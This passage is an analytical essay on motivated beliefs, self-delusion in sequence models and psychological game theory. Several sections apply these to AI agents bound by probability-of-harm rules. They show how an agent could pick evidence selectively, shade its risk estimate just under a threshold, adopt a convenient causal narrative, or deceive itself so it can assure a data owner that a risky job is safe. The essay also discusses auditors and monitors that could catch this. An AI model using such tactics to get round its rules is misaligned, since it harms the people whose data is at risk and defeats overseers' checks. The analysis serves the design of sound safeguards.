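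The designer could instead let a separate guardrail choose the tests. A guardrail that gains nothing from the job has no incentive to choose tests whose errors favor approval. But if it is only told to compare q with τ, it also has no incentive to look for danger, and at q0 = 0.05 it could approve the job without reading any sensor.

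## Changing beliefs without new evidence

Rabin's rule agent chooses what to look at, but it believes whatever the evidence supports. In 1982, the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modeled workers who come to believe, without new evidence, that a dangerous job is safe.

Their model draws on *cognitive dissonance*, a psychological theory about the discomfort people feel after a choice they have reason to doubt. *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle*, a 1996 commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education, describes how higher wages attract workers to a hazardous job and the workers then persuade themselves that it is safe. They therefore don't buy safety equipment, which gives the government a reason to require it. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) adds that the workers have accurate beliefs when they choose an industry and understand that they will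 distort those beliefs later.

An example with invented numbers shows how an agent can gain from this. Suppose a worker's fear is as bad for her as losing 10 if she believes the true risk of an accident, which is 10%, and proportionally less bad if she believes a lower figure. An accident would cost her 100, but she can later pay 6 for equipment that prevents it. She buys the equipment if she believes the risk is at least 6%.

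| Believed risk | Cost of fear | Buys equipment? | Cost of equipment or expected accidents | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | yes | 6 | 16 |
| 6% | 6 | yes | 6 | 12 |
| 0% | 0 | no | 10 | 10 |

She does best to believe there is no risk, even though she then goes without equipment that is worth its price. A law requiring the equipment would lower her total cost to 6, because she could be both fearless and protected. If fear cost half as much, she would lower her estimate of the risk only to 6%, the lowest at which she would still buy the equipment.

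Her belief falls from 10% to zero although she has learned nothing, and she could have predicted the fall. This violates conservation of expected evidence.

### Beliefs that move just far enough

In *Crime and Punishment Again*, Dickens (1986) applied the same idea to crime. He cites experiments in which adults forbade children to play with an attractive toy, threatening some with mild punishment and others with severe. When the adults withdrew the threat several weeks later, the children threatened with severe punishment were more likely to play with the toy. One explanation is that the mild threat did not fully account for the other children's obedience, so they had convinced themselves that the toy wasn't much fun.

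In Dickens's numerical example, a crime is worth 50 to someone who has a 10% chance of being caught. If the punishment is slightly more than 1,043, the expected punishment is about 104, and the person stays honest. But the person loses 10 to cognitive dissonance unless honesty seems better than the crime by at least 100, and it seems better by only 54. Believing that the crime is worth just 4 removes the discomfort. Dickens proves that someone who distorts the belief for this reason changes it exactly as much as necessary, because a larger distortion would cause more mistakes later.

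The mistakes come in a second period, when the chance of being caught is lower. Someone who knew the crime's true value would commit it 48% of the time, but someone with the distorted belief only 4% of the time. If the punishment rises to 1,500, honesty looks better by 100 even at the crime's true value. Nobody then needs to distort their belief, so within this range harsher punishment leads to more crime, and the crime rate rises to a third (Dickens gives 35%, but his formula gives 33%).

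Dickens assumes that people carry the false belief into the second period, and it harms them only for that reason. If they could believe one thing in normal times and another when an opportunity came up, they would avoid the discomfort without the harm.

### Optimal expectations

Brunnermeier and Parker start from pleasure instead of discomfort. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now. But someone who expects to be rich tomorrow will also spend and invest accordingly.

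The model calls a person's happiness at one time *felicity*, which includes the utility that the person expects in future. *Well-being* is average felicity over the person's life, calculated with the true probabilities. *Optimal expectations* are the beliefs that maximize well-being. When someone makes a choice in the first period and receives the outcome in the second, well-being is

W = ½ [Σ b(s) u(s) + Σ p(s) u(s)], summed over the states s,

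where b(s) is the believed probability of a state, p(s) is its true probability, and u(s) is the utility it brings, given the choice that the beliefs lead to. The first sum is anticipation and the second is the average outcome.

The believed probabilities must sum to 1 and must give impossible events probability 0. Someone with a lottery ticket can be certain of winning, but nobody can believe they might win without a ticket. The agent gets its beliefs once, at the start, when convenient beliefs replace the ones the facts support. This replacement violates conservation of expected evidence. The agent then updates by Bayes' rule, so it obeys conservation from then on, as judged by its own probabilities.

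An investor starts with wealth of 1 and can stake any share of it at even odds on an event with a true probability of 0.6. If the investor's utility is the natural logarithm of wealth and they believe the probability is b, their best stake is 2b − 1.

| Believed probability | Share staked | Anticipated utility | Average actual utility | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.0201 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
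| 0.61 | 22% | 0.0244 | 0.0199 | 0.0222 |
| 0.62 | 24% | 0.0291 | 0.0193 | 0.0242 |
| 0.824 | 65% | 0.228 | −0.118 | 0.055 |

Raising the belief from 0.60 to 0.61 raises anticipated utility by 0.0043 and lowers actual utility by only 0.0002. Doubling the bias roughly doubles the gain, to 0.0089, but quadruples the loss, to 0.0008. For a small bias, the gain is *first-order*, or proportional to the bias, while the loss is *second-order*, or proportional to its square. A small bias causes little loss because a stake of 20% is the best one, and stakes close to it do almost as well.

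Some optimism therefore makes the investor better off. More optimism helps until the marginal loss from worse decisions equals the marginal gain in anticipation, which here happens at a belief of about 0.824. At that belief, the investor would do better on average by not betting, but the pleasure of looking forward to the result outweighs the loss.

If well-being depended only on outcomes, accurate beliefs would be best. Brunnermeier and Parker consider it inconsistent to assume that people plan for the future but take no pleasure in expecting it. In their model, people either take a larger position in a risky asset than an investor with accurate beliefs would, or take the opposite position. They may also buy assets that, like lottery tickets, offer a small chance of a large gain but lose money on average.

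Identical people can end up disagreeing. In one example, a risky asset has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of investors put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against the asset.

### Choosing a hopeful causal story

In *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020), people choose a *narrative* instead of choosing probabilities directly. A narrative is a causal model that links an action to its consequences, often through other variables. People then fit this model to real long-run correlations. In equilibrium, they adopt only the combinations of narrative and policy that give them the most anticipatory utility.

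Suppose depression leads teenagers to use social media more, but social media doesn't cause depression. Half of all teenagers are depressed, and half of all households ban social media. Without a ban, all the depressed teenagers and half of the others are heavy users. With a ban, half of the depressed teenagers and none of the others are heavy users. The ban reduces heavy use from 75% to 25% and has no effect on depression.

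Parents who look at the overall figures will find that 75% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 25% of everyone else. A hopeful narrative reads this as ban → less use → less depression. It predicts that the rate of depression with a ban will be

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%,

and that the rate without one will be 62.5%. The true rate is 50% in both cases.

This calculation uses correct frequencies, and its only error is the direction of one arrow. The two predictions average to the true 50%, so checking the average would not reveal the error. But the narrative's prediction for a ban depends on how many households have one. If all of them did, every heavy user would be depressed, along with a third of the others, and the same narrative would predict 50%.

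*News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) extends the model to media companies that keep people engaged by maximizing their audiences' anticipatory utility. False narratives and biased information reinforce each other, and a company can polarize its audience with false narratives alone. *Competing Narratives in Action* (Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial) uses a similar model to explain data on how people protect themselves from infection. Exposure to conflicting information, and not only hope, affected which narratives people adopted.

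### Can people choose what to believe?

One objection is that nobody can believe something just by deciding to. If someone offered you a large sum to believe that it was raining, you couldn't make yourself believe it.

Dickens accepts that dissonance is unconscious but argues that unconscious reactions can still serve a purpose and take account of consequences. He also considers people who always distort their beliefs when they feel discomfort, whether or not it benefits them. Harsher punishment can still increase crime in that case, possibly over a wider range, so the result requires people to react predictably but not to choose their reaction.

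Brunnermeier and Parker likewise describe the process as hard-wired. The process may be that people start with an optimistic estimate and correct it only as far as the stakes justify. They cite experiments in which people report more accurate probabilities when they have more to lose. The people in their model must also be unaware of the process, because anyone who understood it could work backward from the biased belief to the true probability.

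The complaint that such models explain too much is harder to dismiss. Once beliefs can differ from the evidence, an economist can account for almost any behavior by choosing a suitable belief. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that their theory is constrained because the objective determines the beliefs. This is true once the objective is fixed, but an economist still has to decide which feelings count, how much they count, and what limits apply. An earlier version of their paper weighted felicity differently across periods. Their prediction that an investor will either take a larger position or bet the opposite way also allows very different behavior.

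Bénabou's *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* combines much of this research in a single flexible model and compares its predictions with experiments and observations. The evidence on dangerous jobs is mixed. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers, in which only 24% of those in the safest industries considered their jobs dangerous, and the proportion rose with the injury rate. Viscusi and O'Connor's *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984) reports that workers who saw risks in their jobs were paid more for them. These findings are evidence against the idea that workers believe their jobs carry no risk, but workers may still underestimate risk in general, because they would rank the industries correctly even if they all believed the risk was half its true level.

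Some of the psychological evidence may also be weaker than it looks. Organizations and Markets' *The Igon Value of Cognitive Dissonance* (2009), a blog post, describes a talk in which Keith Chen of Yale argued that nearly all experiments on dissonance after a choice have a statistical flaw. When someone chooses between two items they rated equally, the choice can reveal a preference that the ratings were too rough to show. If they then rate the chosen item higher, their preferences may not have changed. This criticism does not clearly apply to the toy experiments, which compared children who had faced different threats.

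### Mistaking an action for evidence

A system can also deceive itself without gaining anything. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can happen to a *sequence model*, which learns to predict the next item in a series, as language models do.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from records of what the expert did and found, but the records omit what the expert knew. It learns to predict, correctly, that the expert will open each box with probability 1/2 and will then find the prize.

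Now the model has to act like the expert. It picks a box at random, as its predictions suggest, and adds the choice to its record. In every earlier record, whoever opened a box knew that the prize was in it. The model therefore predicts with certainty that the prize is in whichever box it picked, but it is wrong half the time.

If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box that the model opens, the mistaken update is

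P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′).

The term P(a | θ) describes how the expert would choose, given the location of the prize. It doesn't apply to the model's choice, because the location had no influence on it. Ortega and colleagues remove the error by treating the action as an *intervention*, written do(a), which means setting the action from outside and ignoring its usual causes. The term then drops out, leaving

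P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2.

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. But the method requires a correct account of what causes what. If someone always put the prize in whichever box the model had already chosen, the model's certainty that the prize is there would be justified.

The same error can make a model more confident in an option that has just failed. In another example, the model chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries machine 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6, while the failure divides them by only 3, so the model's probability for machine 3 rises from 0.2 to 0.33. If it treated the choice as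 an intervention, the probability would fall to 0.08. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each method. Two of the runs with the error settled on a bad machine, while all three runs with interventions mostly chose the best machine by the end.

Ortega and colleagues train a model to avoid the error by having it predict the expert's action and then take an action of its own. The expert then says what they would have done, and the training corrects the prediction. This requires an expert who is available throughout training, and they did not have a general solution for models that learn only from recordings. The error matters less when the model can observe nearly everything the expert knew.

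In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues describe a language model that has to name the author of a research paper. It guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own guess as evidence and keeps giving the same answer. They also trained a small model on records of players opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time. The players knew the correct settings of the other five, but these were not given to the model, and it learned to expect success even when it had only guessed. To correct this without an expert, the researchers retrained the model on its own attempts, marking them as failures when the lock stayed shut. Their measure of delusion, the gap between the model's predictions and the true probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the lock about as often as before, so it had mainly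 become better at recognizing failure.

### The same beliefs under a prohibition

None of these works includes a rule that forbids actions when the probability of harm is too high, so the following is an inference from their models. It again uses the job worth 0.1 and the threshold τ = 0.1.

Suppose an agent can lower its belief q by 0.02 without any evidence. The table compares its gain under a belief-dependent reward of 1 − q with its gain as a rule agent.

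| Harm probability supported by the evidence | Harm probability the agent believes | Gain from a reward of 1 − q | Rule agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 |

With the reward, an agent gains from some bias at almost every starting belief, but with the rule it gains only if the bias moves q across the threshold. If it does, even a tiny change can be worth the full value of the job. Like the people in Dickens's model, the rule agent has no reason to bias its belief more than it must.

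If self-deception didn't reduce its utility, the agent could also move q from 0.3 to 0.1 and always run the job, just as it could by resetting its predictive model. Larger distortions may be harder, though. If lowering q by some amount reduces the agent's utility by the same amount, an agent at 0.12 loses 0.02 to gain permission worth 0.1. An agent at 0.3 would lose 0.2, so it leaves its belief alone. But if it then got two "safe" readings from the 60% sensor, q would fall to 0.16, and the agent would gain by distorting its belief the rest of the way to 0.1.

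An auditor could detect this by comparing beliefs with results. If the agent had chosen its evidence selectively but updated honestly, jobs permitted at q = 0.1 would cause harm 10% of the time. If it had shaded its beliefs down from 0.12, those jobs would cause harm 12% of the time. The auditor would need records of many jobs to see such a small difference.

Under a prohibition, the rule agent distorts its beliefs only to change which action is allowed. The people in *Optimal Expectations* have no reason to distort their beliefs in order to change their actions, and the resulting changes in their actions limit their optimism. Running a dangerous job doesn't discourage the rule agent's false belief, because the agent gives no weight to the harm.

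The agent loses by holding the false belief only if the belief changes another of its decisions. Suppose the job is harmful exactly when a disk is faulty, and the agent has results worth 0.4 on that disk. It will lose them if the disk is faulty, whether or not the job runs. Moving them to safety would lower its utility by 0.05. At q = 0.3, the expected loss from leaving them is 0.12, so it would move them. If it believes q is 0.1, it expects to lose only 0.04 and leaves them there. The false belief therefore lowers its expected utility by 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, which is less than the job is worth. If the value of the results and the utility lost by moving them were both doubled, the false belief would lower its expected utility by 0.14, and the agent would do better to keep an accurate one. In the original case, an agent that starts with q = 0.12 loses nothing by changing its belief to 0.1,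 because it would leave its results on the disk at either belief.

Designers could therefore discourage self-deception by making the rule use a belief that the agent needs for its own purposes. This would fail if the agent could keep one estimate for the rule and another for everything else.

The agent could also get permission through its choice of narrative. Suppose operators run jobs at low priority mainly when they know the jobs are harmless, so only 8% of past low-priority jobs destroyed data. That record is accurate, but low priority does nothing to protect the data. If the agent adopts a narrative in which low priority prevents harm, then q = 0.08, and it can get permission by lowering the priority.

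A sequence model could make this kind of mistake even with no goal of running the job. Suppose it learns from records of an expert who reads the 95% sensor and runs the job only after a "safe" reading, but the records leave out the readings. In the records, the expert runs the job 68% of the time, and 2.2% of those runs cause harm. The model imitates the expert and proposes the job 68% of the time, without reading the sensor. If the rule treats the proposal as evidence, it sets q at 0.022 and permits the job. The job then destroys the data in 30% of those runs, or 20.4% of all cases.

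Treating the proposal as an intervention leaves q at 0.3, so the rule forbids the job. A separate guardrail trained on the same records would need the same correction, because it could also wrongly treat the agent's proposal as the expert's judgment. Retraining the model on its own attempts could also correct the estimate, but outside a simulation this would mean letting the model run jobs that destroy data 30% of the time.

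The error can also make a rule too strict. Records of firefighters would show that people mostly use extinguishers near damaging fires. A guardrail that treated each use of an extinguisher as evidence of danger might forbid a robot to pick one up.

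## Games in which payoffs depend on what players believe

In the models so far, an agent's reward or rule depended on its own beliefs about the world. People also respond to what others expect of them. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, give the example of a taxi passenger who tips what she thinks the driver expects, because she would feel guilty if she gave less. Suppose each dollar she falls short feels as bad as losing $2. If she thinks the driver expects $5, her total loss, counting guilt, is $5 if she tips $5, $4 + $2 = $6 if she tips $4, and $10 if she tips nothing.

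In ordinary game theory, a player's payoff depends only on what the players do, so a driver's expectations about a tip could not affect how much it is best to give. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced *psychological games*, in which payoffs can also depend on the players' beliefs.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A player's *first-order belief* is a probability distribution over what the other players will do. A *second-order belief* also covers the others' first-order beliefs, a third-order belief covers their second-order beliefs, and so on. The driver's expectation of the tip is first-order, and the passenger's guess about that expectation is second-order.

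The whole sequence is a *belief hierarchy*. It must be coherent, meaning that beliefs of different orders agree wherever they cover the same thing. Players must also be certain that everyone else's beliefs are coherent, that everyone else is certain of this, and so on. In the 1989 model, a player's utility depends on the game's outcome and the player's own hierarchy.

In an ordinary *Nash equilibrium*, each player has a strategy, and nobody can gain by changing only their own. A psychological equilibrium consists of strategies σ and belief hierarchies b that meet two conditions:

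b = β(σ)

u_i(b_i, σ) ≥ u_i(b_i, σ with player i's strategy changed), for every player i and every possible change.

Here β(σ) stands for the hierarchies in which everyone is certain that the players will follow σ, certain that everyone else is certain of it, and so on. The same beliefs b_i appear on both sides of the second condition, so a player considering a different strategy treats all beliefs as fixed. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, describe this as a test of whether anyone would want to change what they intended to do if everyone knew everyone's intentions.

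*Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from the 1989 paper. Someone submits a proposal, which goes to one of two reviewers with equal probability. The first reviewer gets a payoff of 1 for rejecting it and 6c for accepting it, where c is the chance of acceptance she thinks the proposer expects. The second reviewer always prefers to reject it.

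Let a be the probability that the first reviewer accepts, so that the overall chance of acceptance is a/2. In equilibrium, the proposer expects this chance and the reviewer knows it, so accepting is worth 6 · a/2 = 3a to her. She prefers to accept if 3a is more than 1 and to reject if it is less. There are therefore equilibria at a = 0, a = 1/3 and a = 1.

The proposer makes no decisions but has feelings about the result. His payoff is 1 + 2c if the proposal is accepted and −8c if it is rejected, where c is now his own confidence.

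| First reviewer accepts | Proposer's confidence | Proposer's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 of the time | 1/6 | −0.89 |
| always | 1/2 | −1 |

### No self-deception, by definition

In the last equilibrium, the proposer would be happier if he secretly expected rejection. His confidence would be zero, so he would get 1 from an acceptance and 0 from a rejection, for an average of 0.5 instead of −1. The first reviewer would still accept the proposal as long as she thought he was confident.

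The definition of equilibrium excludes this possibility because it requires the proposer's confidence to equal the true chance of acceptance. For the same reason, the optimistic investor in *Optimal Expectations* could not be part of a psychological equilibrium. The theory assumes that people's beliefs are accurate, so it can show how belief-dependent rewards affect such people but not that they would keep their beliefs accurate.

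The players also can't change anyone else's beliefs by changing their plans. In *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, Geanakoplos (1996) uses the example of an executioner who wants to surprise a prisoner to show how this can leave players worse off. Being free to change his mind hurts the executioner, although it seems to help him, because it changes what the prisoner expects.

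### A trust game with guilt

Battigalli and Dufwenberg identify four restrictions in the 1989 framework. A player's utility can depend only on that player's own beliefs, and only on those held before the game starts. It can depend on plans only through the outcomes they lead to, and the analysis assumes that players reach an equilibrium. Their more general framework removes all four restrictions, and they illustrate it with a game about trust.

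Ann can stay out, which gives her and Bob $1 each, or trust Bob with $4. If she trusts him, he can split the money equally or keep it all. A selfish Bob would keep it all, so Ann would stay out.

Now suppose Bob feels guilty when he lets Ann down. Economists have tested such *guilt aversion* in the laboratory. In this model, his utility is

Bob's money − θ · max(0, what Ann expected to get − what she gets),

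where θ measures how sensitive he is to guilt. Let α be the probability, in Ann's mind at the start, that Bob would share if she trusted him. If she trusts him, she expects 2α. If he then grabs, she gets 0, so with θ = 2.5 his utility is 4 − 5α.

Bob doesn't know α, so he has to estimate it. If β is his estimate after Ann trusts him, he shares when

2 > 4 − 5β, or β > 2/5.

Ann trusts him if 2α is more than the 1 she gets by staying out. In equilibrium α and β are equal and match what Bob would do, which leaves three possibilities:

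| α and β | Ann | Bob, if trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trusts Bob | shares |
| 2/5 | stays out | is indifferent |
| 0 | stays out | grabs |

The two equilibria without trust look less plausible if Bob learns from what Ann does. She would trust him only if she thought he was at least 50% likely to share. When she trusts him, he can infer that α is at least 1/2, so β is at least 1/2 too, and he shares. Ann can foresee this, so she trusts him. This reasoning, called *forward induction*, requires Bob's utility to depend on his updated belief β, which the 1989 framework does not allow.

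Battigalli and Dufwenberg's version of equilibrium does not capture the argument either, because it treats an unexpected move as a mistake. In the equilibrium where Ann expects Bob to grab, he would see her trust as a mistake and still think she expected nothing. They therefore also analyze *rationalizability*, which identifies what players could do if they were rational and believed each other to be rational, without assuming that their beliefs match actual play.

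Longer chains of reasoning can make even a less sensitive Bob share. If θ = 1.6, he shares only if β is above 0.625, so a single act of trust, which shows only that α is at least 0.5, is no longer enough. But suppose Ann can also choose between a small project, which gives each of them $1.50 if Bob shares, and a large one, which gives each of them $2. She would choose the small project only if she thought he would share with probability at least 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. That is above 0.625, so Bob would share, and Ann can count on getting $1.50. She would then choose the large project only if she thought he would share with probability at least 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so he would share there too. Ann therefore chooses the large project, which is safe because the small one was also available.

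### Whose beliefs, and which plans

Bob's guilt can depend on α, Ann's actual expectation, or on β, his estimate of it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that he makes the same choices in both cases, because even when his guilt depends on α, he has to act on his estimate of it.

The two versions differ if Bob can deceive himself. Suppose Ann fully expects him to share, but he persuades himself that she expects nothing, and so grabs the money. If his utility depends on β, he gets the full 4. If it depends on α, he gets 4 − 5 = −1, less than the 2 he would have got from sharing. While his beliefs are still accurate, Bob would therefore want to deceive himself in the first version but not in the second. Hibbard's model-based utility relies on the same distinction.

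Some motives concern other people's beliefs. A doctor may worry about how anxious a diagnosis will make a patient, and a job seeker may want a neighbor's respect. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, discuss Douglas Bernheim's model of fashion. Each person has a favorite brightness of clothing but wants others to think that this favorite is close to the fashionable one. If nobody can observe anyone's true taste, everyone may wear the fashionable brightness. If everyone's taste becomes known afterwards, everyone wears what they like. What observers will learn after the last move therefore affects how people dress, whereas in an ordinary game it would make no difference.

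Guilt can also depend on plans. Suppose that, after Bob shares, Ann could still destroy the money. If she had planned to do this, she expected to get nothing, so Bob would not let her down by grabbing the money, and his utility from grabbing would be 4 instead of 4 − 5α. The 2020 survey treats a plan as a player's belief about their own future behavior and distinguishes it from what the player actually does.

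### Guilt replaced by a prohibition

None of these papers replaces Bob's guilt with a rule, so this example is an inference from their models. Suppose Bob feels no guilt but may grab the money only if β is at most 2/5. The table gives his best possible payoff after Ann trusts him.

| β | With guilt | Under the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, by grabbing | 4, by grabbing |
| 0.2 | 3, by grabbing | 4, by grabbing |
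| 0.4 | 2, either way | 4, by grabbing |
| 0.5 | 2, by sharing | 2, by sharing |
| 1 | 2, by sharing | 2, by sharing |

Bob acts the same way under guilt and under the rule except at β = 0.4, where guilt leaves him indifferent and the rule lets him grab. The middle equilibrium therefore disappears under the rule, and the other two remain. The two versions of Bob resemble Rabin's preference agent and rule agent. If β fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the guilty Bob would gain nothing and the rule-following Bob would gain 2, so only the rule-following Bob might avoid finding out what Ann expected.

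Forward induction still protects Ann, because Bob can infer from her trust that α is at least 0.5, and the rule then forbids him to grab. If the rule's threshold were 0.6, her trust alone would not stop him.

The rule must also specify when Ann's expectation counts. If it used her expectation when Bob acts, he could wait until she had trusted him and then announce that he was going to grab the money. Her expectation would fall to zero, and the rule would allow him to grab it. The guilt formula avoids this problem by using her initial expectation.

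### A rule that leaves no equilibrium

Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that a psychological game has at least one equilibrium if its payoffs are continuous, meaning that small changes in beliefs cause only small changes in payoffs. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013) point out in *Language-based Games* that the 1989 analysis also relies on continuity. Payoffs under a prohibition are not continuous, because they jump when a belief crosses the threshold.

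A game with a jump may still have an equilibrium, as the trust game does. That game's prohibition pushes Bob toward doing what Ann expects, so her expectation can confirm itself. A rule that permits an action only when it is unexpected instead pushes a player away from doing what is expected.

The 2013 paper describes a man, also called Bob, who wants to propose to Alice only if it would surprise her. The following counterexample adapts that story and is not in the paper. Bob gains 1 by proposing and 0 by waiting. He may propose only if p, the probability Alice assigns to a proposal, is at most 50%.

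| Alice's belief | What Bob does | The belief that would have been correct |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.5 | proposes | p = 1 |
| p > 0.5 | waits | p = 0 |

Alice is wrong in both rows, so there is no equilibrium. Bob can't solve this by tossing a coin, because he would follow the coin only if he were indifferent between proposing and waiting, and he never is. When the rule permits a proposal, proposing is worth 1 more to him than waiting.

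A smooth penalty restores an equilibrium. Suppose Bob may always propose, but proposing is worth 1 − 2p to him, where p is the probability Alice assigns to his proposing, and waiting is worth 0. He prefers to propose if p is below 0.5 and to wait if it is above. At p = 0.5 he is indifferent, so he is willing to propose with probability 0.5, and Alice's belief is then correct.

Bjorndahl and colleagues prove a similar result for a game they call *indignant altruism*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

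| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff. In this version, a player who defects gets −1 if the other player was certain they would, because nobody wants to confirm such a low opinion of themselves. If Alice cooperates with any probability above zero, Bob can't be certain that she will defect, so the ordinary payoffs apply and she would do better never to cooperate. But if she never cooperates, Bob is certain that she will defect, and she would do better to cooperate. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even when players can choose at random.

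Bjorndahl and colleagues trace the problem to the sudden change in payoff when the other player's belief reaches 100%. They suggest that the idea of equilibrium may be at fault, because it requires players to choose as if everyone knew their strategies. A player who wants to surprise another can't succeed under that assumption.

Without an equilibrium, Alice can't form an accurate expectation of Bob. He can still obey his rule, because if he knows what she expects, he can always tell whether a proposal is allowed. Suppose he brings her surprise gifts under the same rule, and she estimates the chance of a gift each day as the share of past days on which he brought one, starting from zero. He then brings a gift every other day, beginning with the first. Her estimate settles near 50%, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every gift. If Alice noticed it, she would expect the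 next gift, and the rule would forbid Bob from bringing it.

### Possible repairs

Any continuous penalty, however steep, would restore an equilibrium if it made proposing better than waiting at p = 0 and worse at p = 1. For example, the value of a proposal could fall from 1 to −1 as p rises from 0.49 to 0.51. But in the resulting equilibrium, Bob must be indifferent between proposing and waiting, so he gains nothing by proposing.

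Bob does better if the probability of permission changes gradually with p. Suppose a guardrail allows a proposal with a probability that falls linearly from 1 at p = 0.4 to 0 at p = 0.6. Between those points, the probability is 3 − 5p. Bob proposes whenever he is allowed to, so Alice is right if p = 3 − 5p, which gives p = 0.5. Bob then gets 0.5 on average.

Economists also study *generalized games*, in which the actions open to one player depend on what the others do. Bob's rule could be modeled this way, as a limit on his probability of proposing. The standard theorems on the existence of equilibria would still not apply, because they require the set of permitted choices to vary continuously. Bob's set changes suddenly when p passes 0.5, from all probabilities to only zero. A cap of 3 − 5p between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 would vary continuously and give the same equilibrium as random permission.

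The designer could instead limit Bob's plan and leave Alice's belief out of the rule. If Bob may choose any plan in which he proposes with a probability of at most 0.5, he proposes half the time, Alice expects this, and he again averages 0.5. This corresponds to a plan-level limit on harm. Someone would have to make sure that Bob followed the plan, because if he tossed a coin to decide and it came up "wait", he would want to toss it again.

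Like Geanakoplos's executioner, Bob can gain from such a commitment, even if he faces only the smooth penalty. If Alice knew that he was bound to propose with probability s, his average payoff would be s · (1 − 2s), which is highest at s = 0.25, where it is 0.125. Without the commitment he gets 0. He would not keep to a probability of 0.25, because if Alice expected that, he would prefer to propose every time.

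Another approach is to give up equilibrium and ask only which actions are rationalizable. Bob might propose because he thinks Alice doesn't expect it. She might not expect it because she thinks he believes she does expect it. The same reasoning can justify waiting, so both actions are rationalizable and the theory doesn't predict which he will choose. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that games of their type always have a rationalizable strategy if the payoffs depend on a finite list of statements, such as "Alice believes that Bob will propose".

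If the list is infinite, a player may not even have a rationalizable choice. In another of their examples, Bob has none, because he won't propose if Alice has any suspicion that he will, or if she suspects that he thinks she suspects it, and so on without end.

Bjorndahl and colleagues also show that an equilibrium can include surprise if the model allows players to be wrong about whom they are facing. One type of player intends action a and another intends action b. The opponent knows what each type would do but always mistakes each type for the other, so each type surprises the opponent by doing what it intended.

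### Rules about harm, surprise and deception

A rule about the probability of harm concerns the agent's own belief. In the job and sensor example, whether the data is at risk does not depend on what anyone expects the agent to do, so the problem in the proposal example does not arise, though it can if someone else influences the harm.

Suppose the job is harmless unless a saboteur tampers with it. Tampering lowers the saboteur's payoff by 0.5, but raises it by 1 if the job then runs. The job is worth 0.1 to a rule agent, which may run it only if the probability of sabotage is at most 0.1. If the agent believes the probability is within that limit, it always runs the job, so the saboteur always tampers. If it believes the probability is higher, it never runs the job, so the saboteur never tampers. No equilibrium exists, because the agent's belief is wrong in both cases.

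With a preference agent, the game has an equilibrium in which the saboteur tampers 10% of the time and the agent runs the job half the time, which leaves both indifferent. The rule agent can reach the same result if the probability that its rule permits the job falls steadily from 1 at q = 0.05 to 0 at q = 0.15. This gradual rule restores an equilibrium here, although it did not stop the agent from choosing its evidence selectively.

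Bob's rule about surprise depends on whether Alice expects a proposal. He can't observe her belief directly, so in practice he applies the rule to his estimate of it, which is a second-order belief. He can get to a point where the rule permits him to propose by making a proposal seem less likely to Alice, or by wrongly persuading himself that she doesn't expect one.

A rule against deceiving someone involves both kinds of belief, because the agent has to compare what it believes with what it expects the other person to believe. Suppose the agent puts the probability that the job causes harm at 0.3. It expects that if it told the owner of the data that the job is safe, she would put the probability at 0.05. A rule forbids any statement that the agent expects to leave her estimate more than 0.1 below its own. The gap here would be 0.25, so the agent may not tell her that the job is safe.

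The agent could comply by adding a warning that keeps her estimate at 0.2 or above. It could also get permission to mislead her by changing one of its own beliefs:

| Change in the agent's beliefs | Its own estimate | The estimate it expects her to have | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| it persuades itself that the job is safer | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| it persuades itself that she will doubt the statement | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

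If the agent must also keep q at or below 0.1, the change in the second row satisfies both rules. The agent may then run the job and assure the owner that it is safe. A separate monitor could instead compare the owner's real belief with the best available evidence. The agent's self-deception would then achieve nothing, for the same reason that it harms a Bob whose guilt depends on α. But the monitor would need a way to find out what the owner believes.

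A designer can use psychological game theory to express rules like these, but not to decide which one to write. In *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) acknowledge that the framework is abstract and gives little guidance on how to model particular motives.

### Finding equilibria by computer

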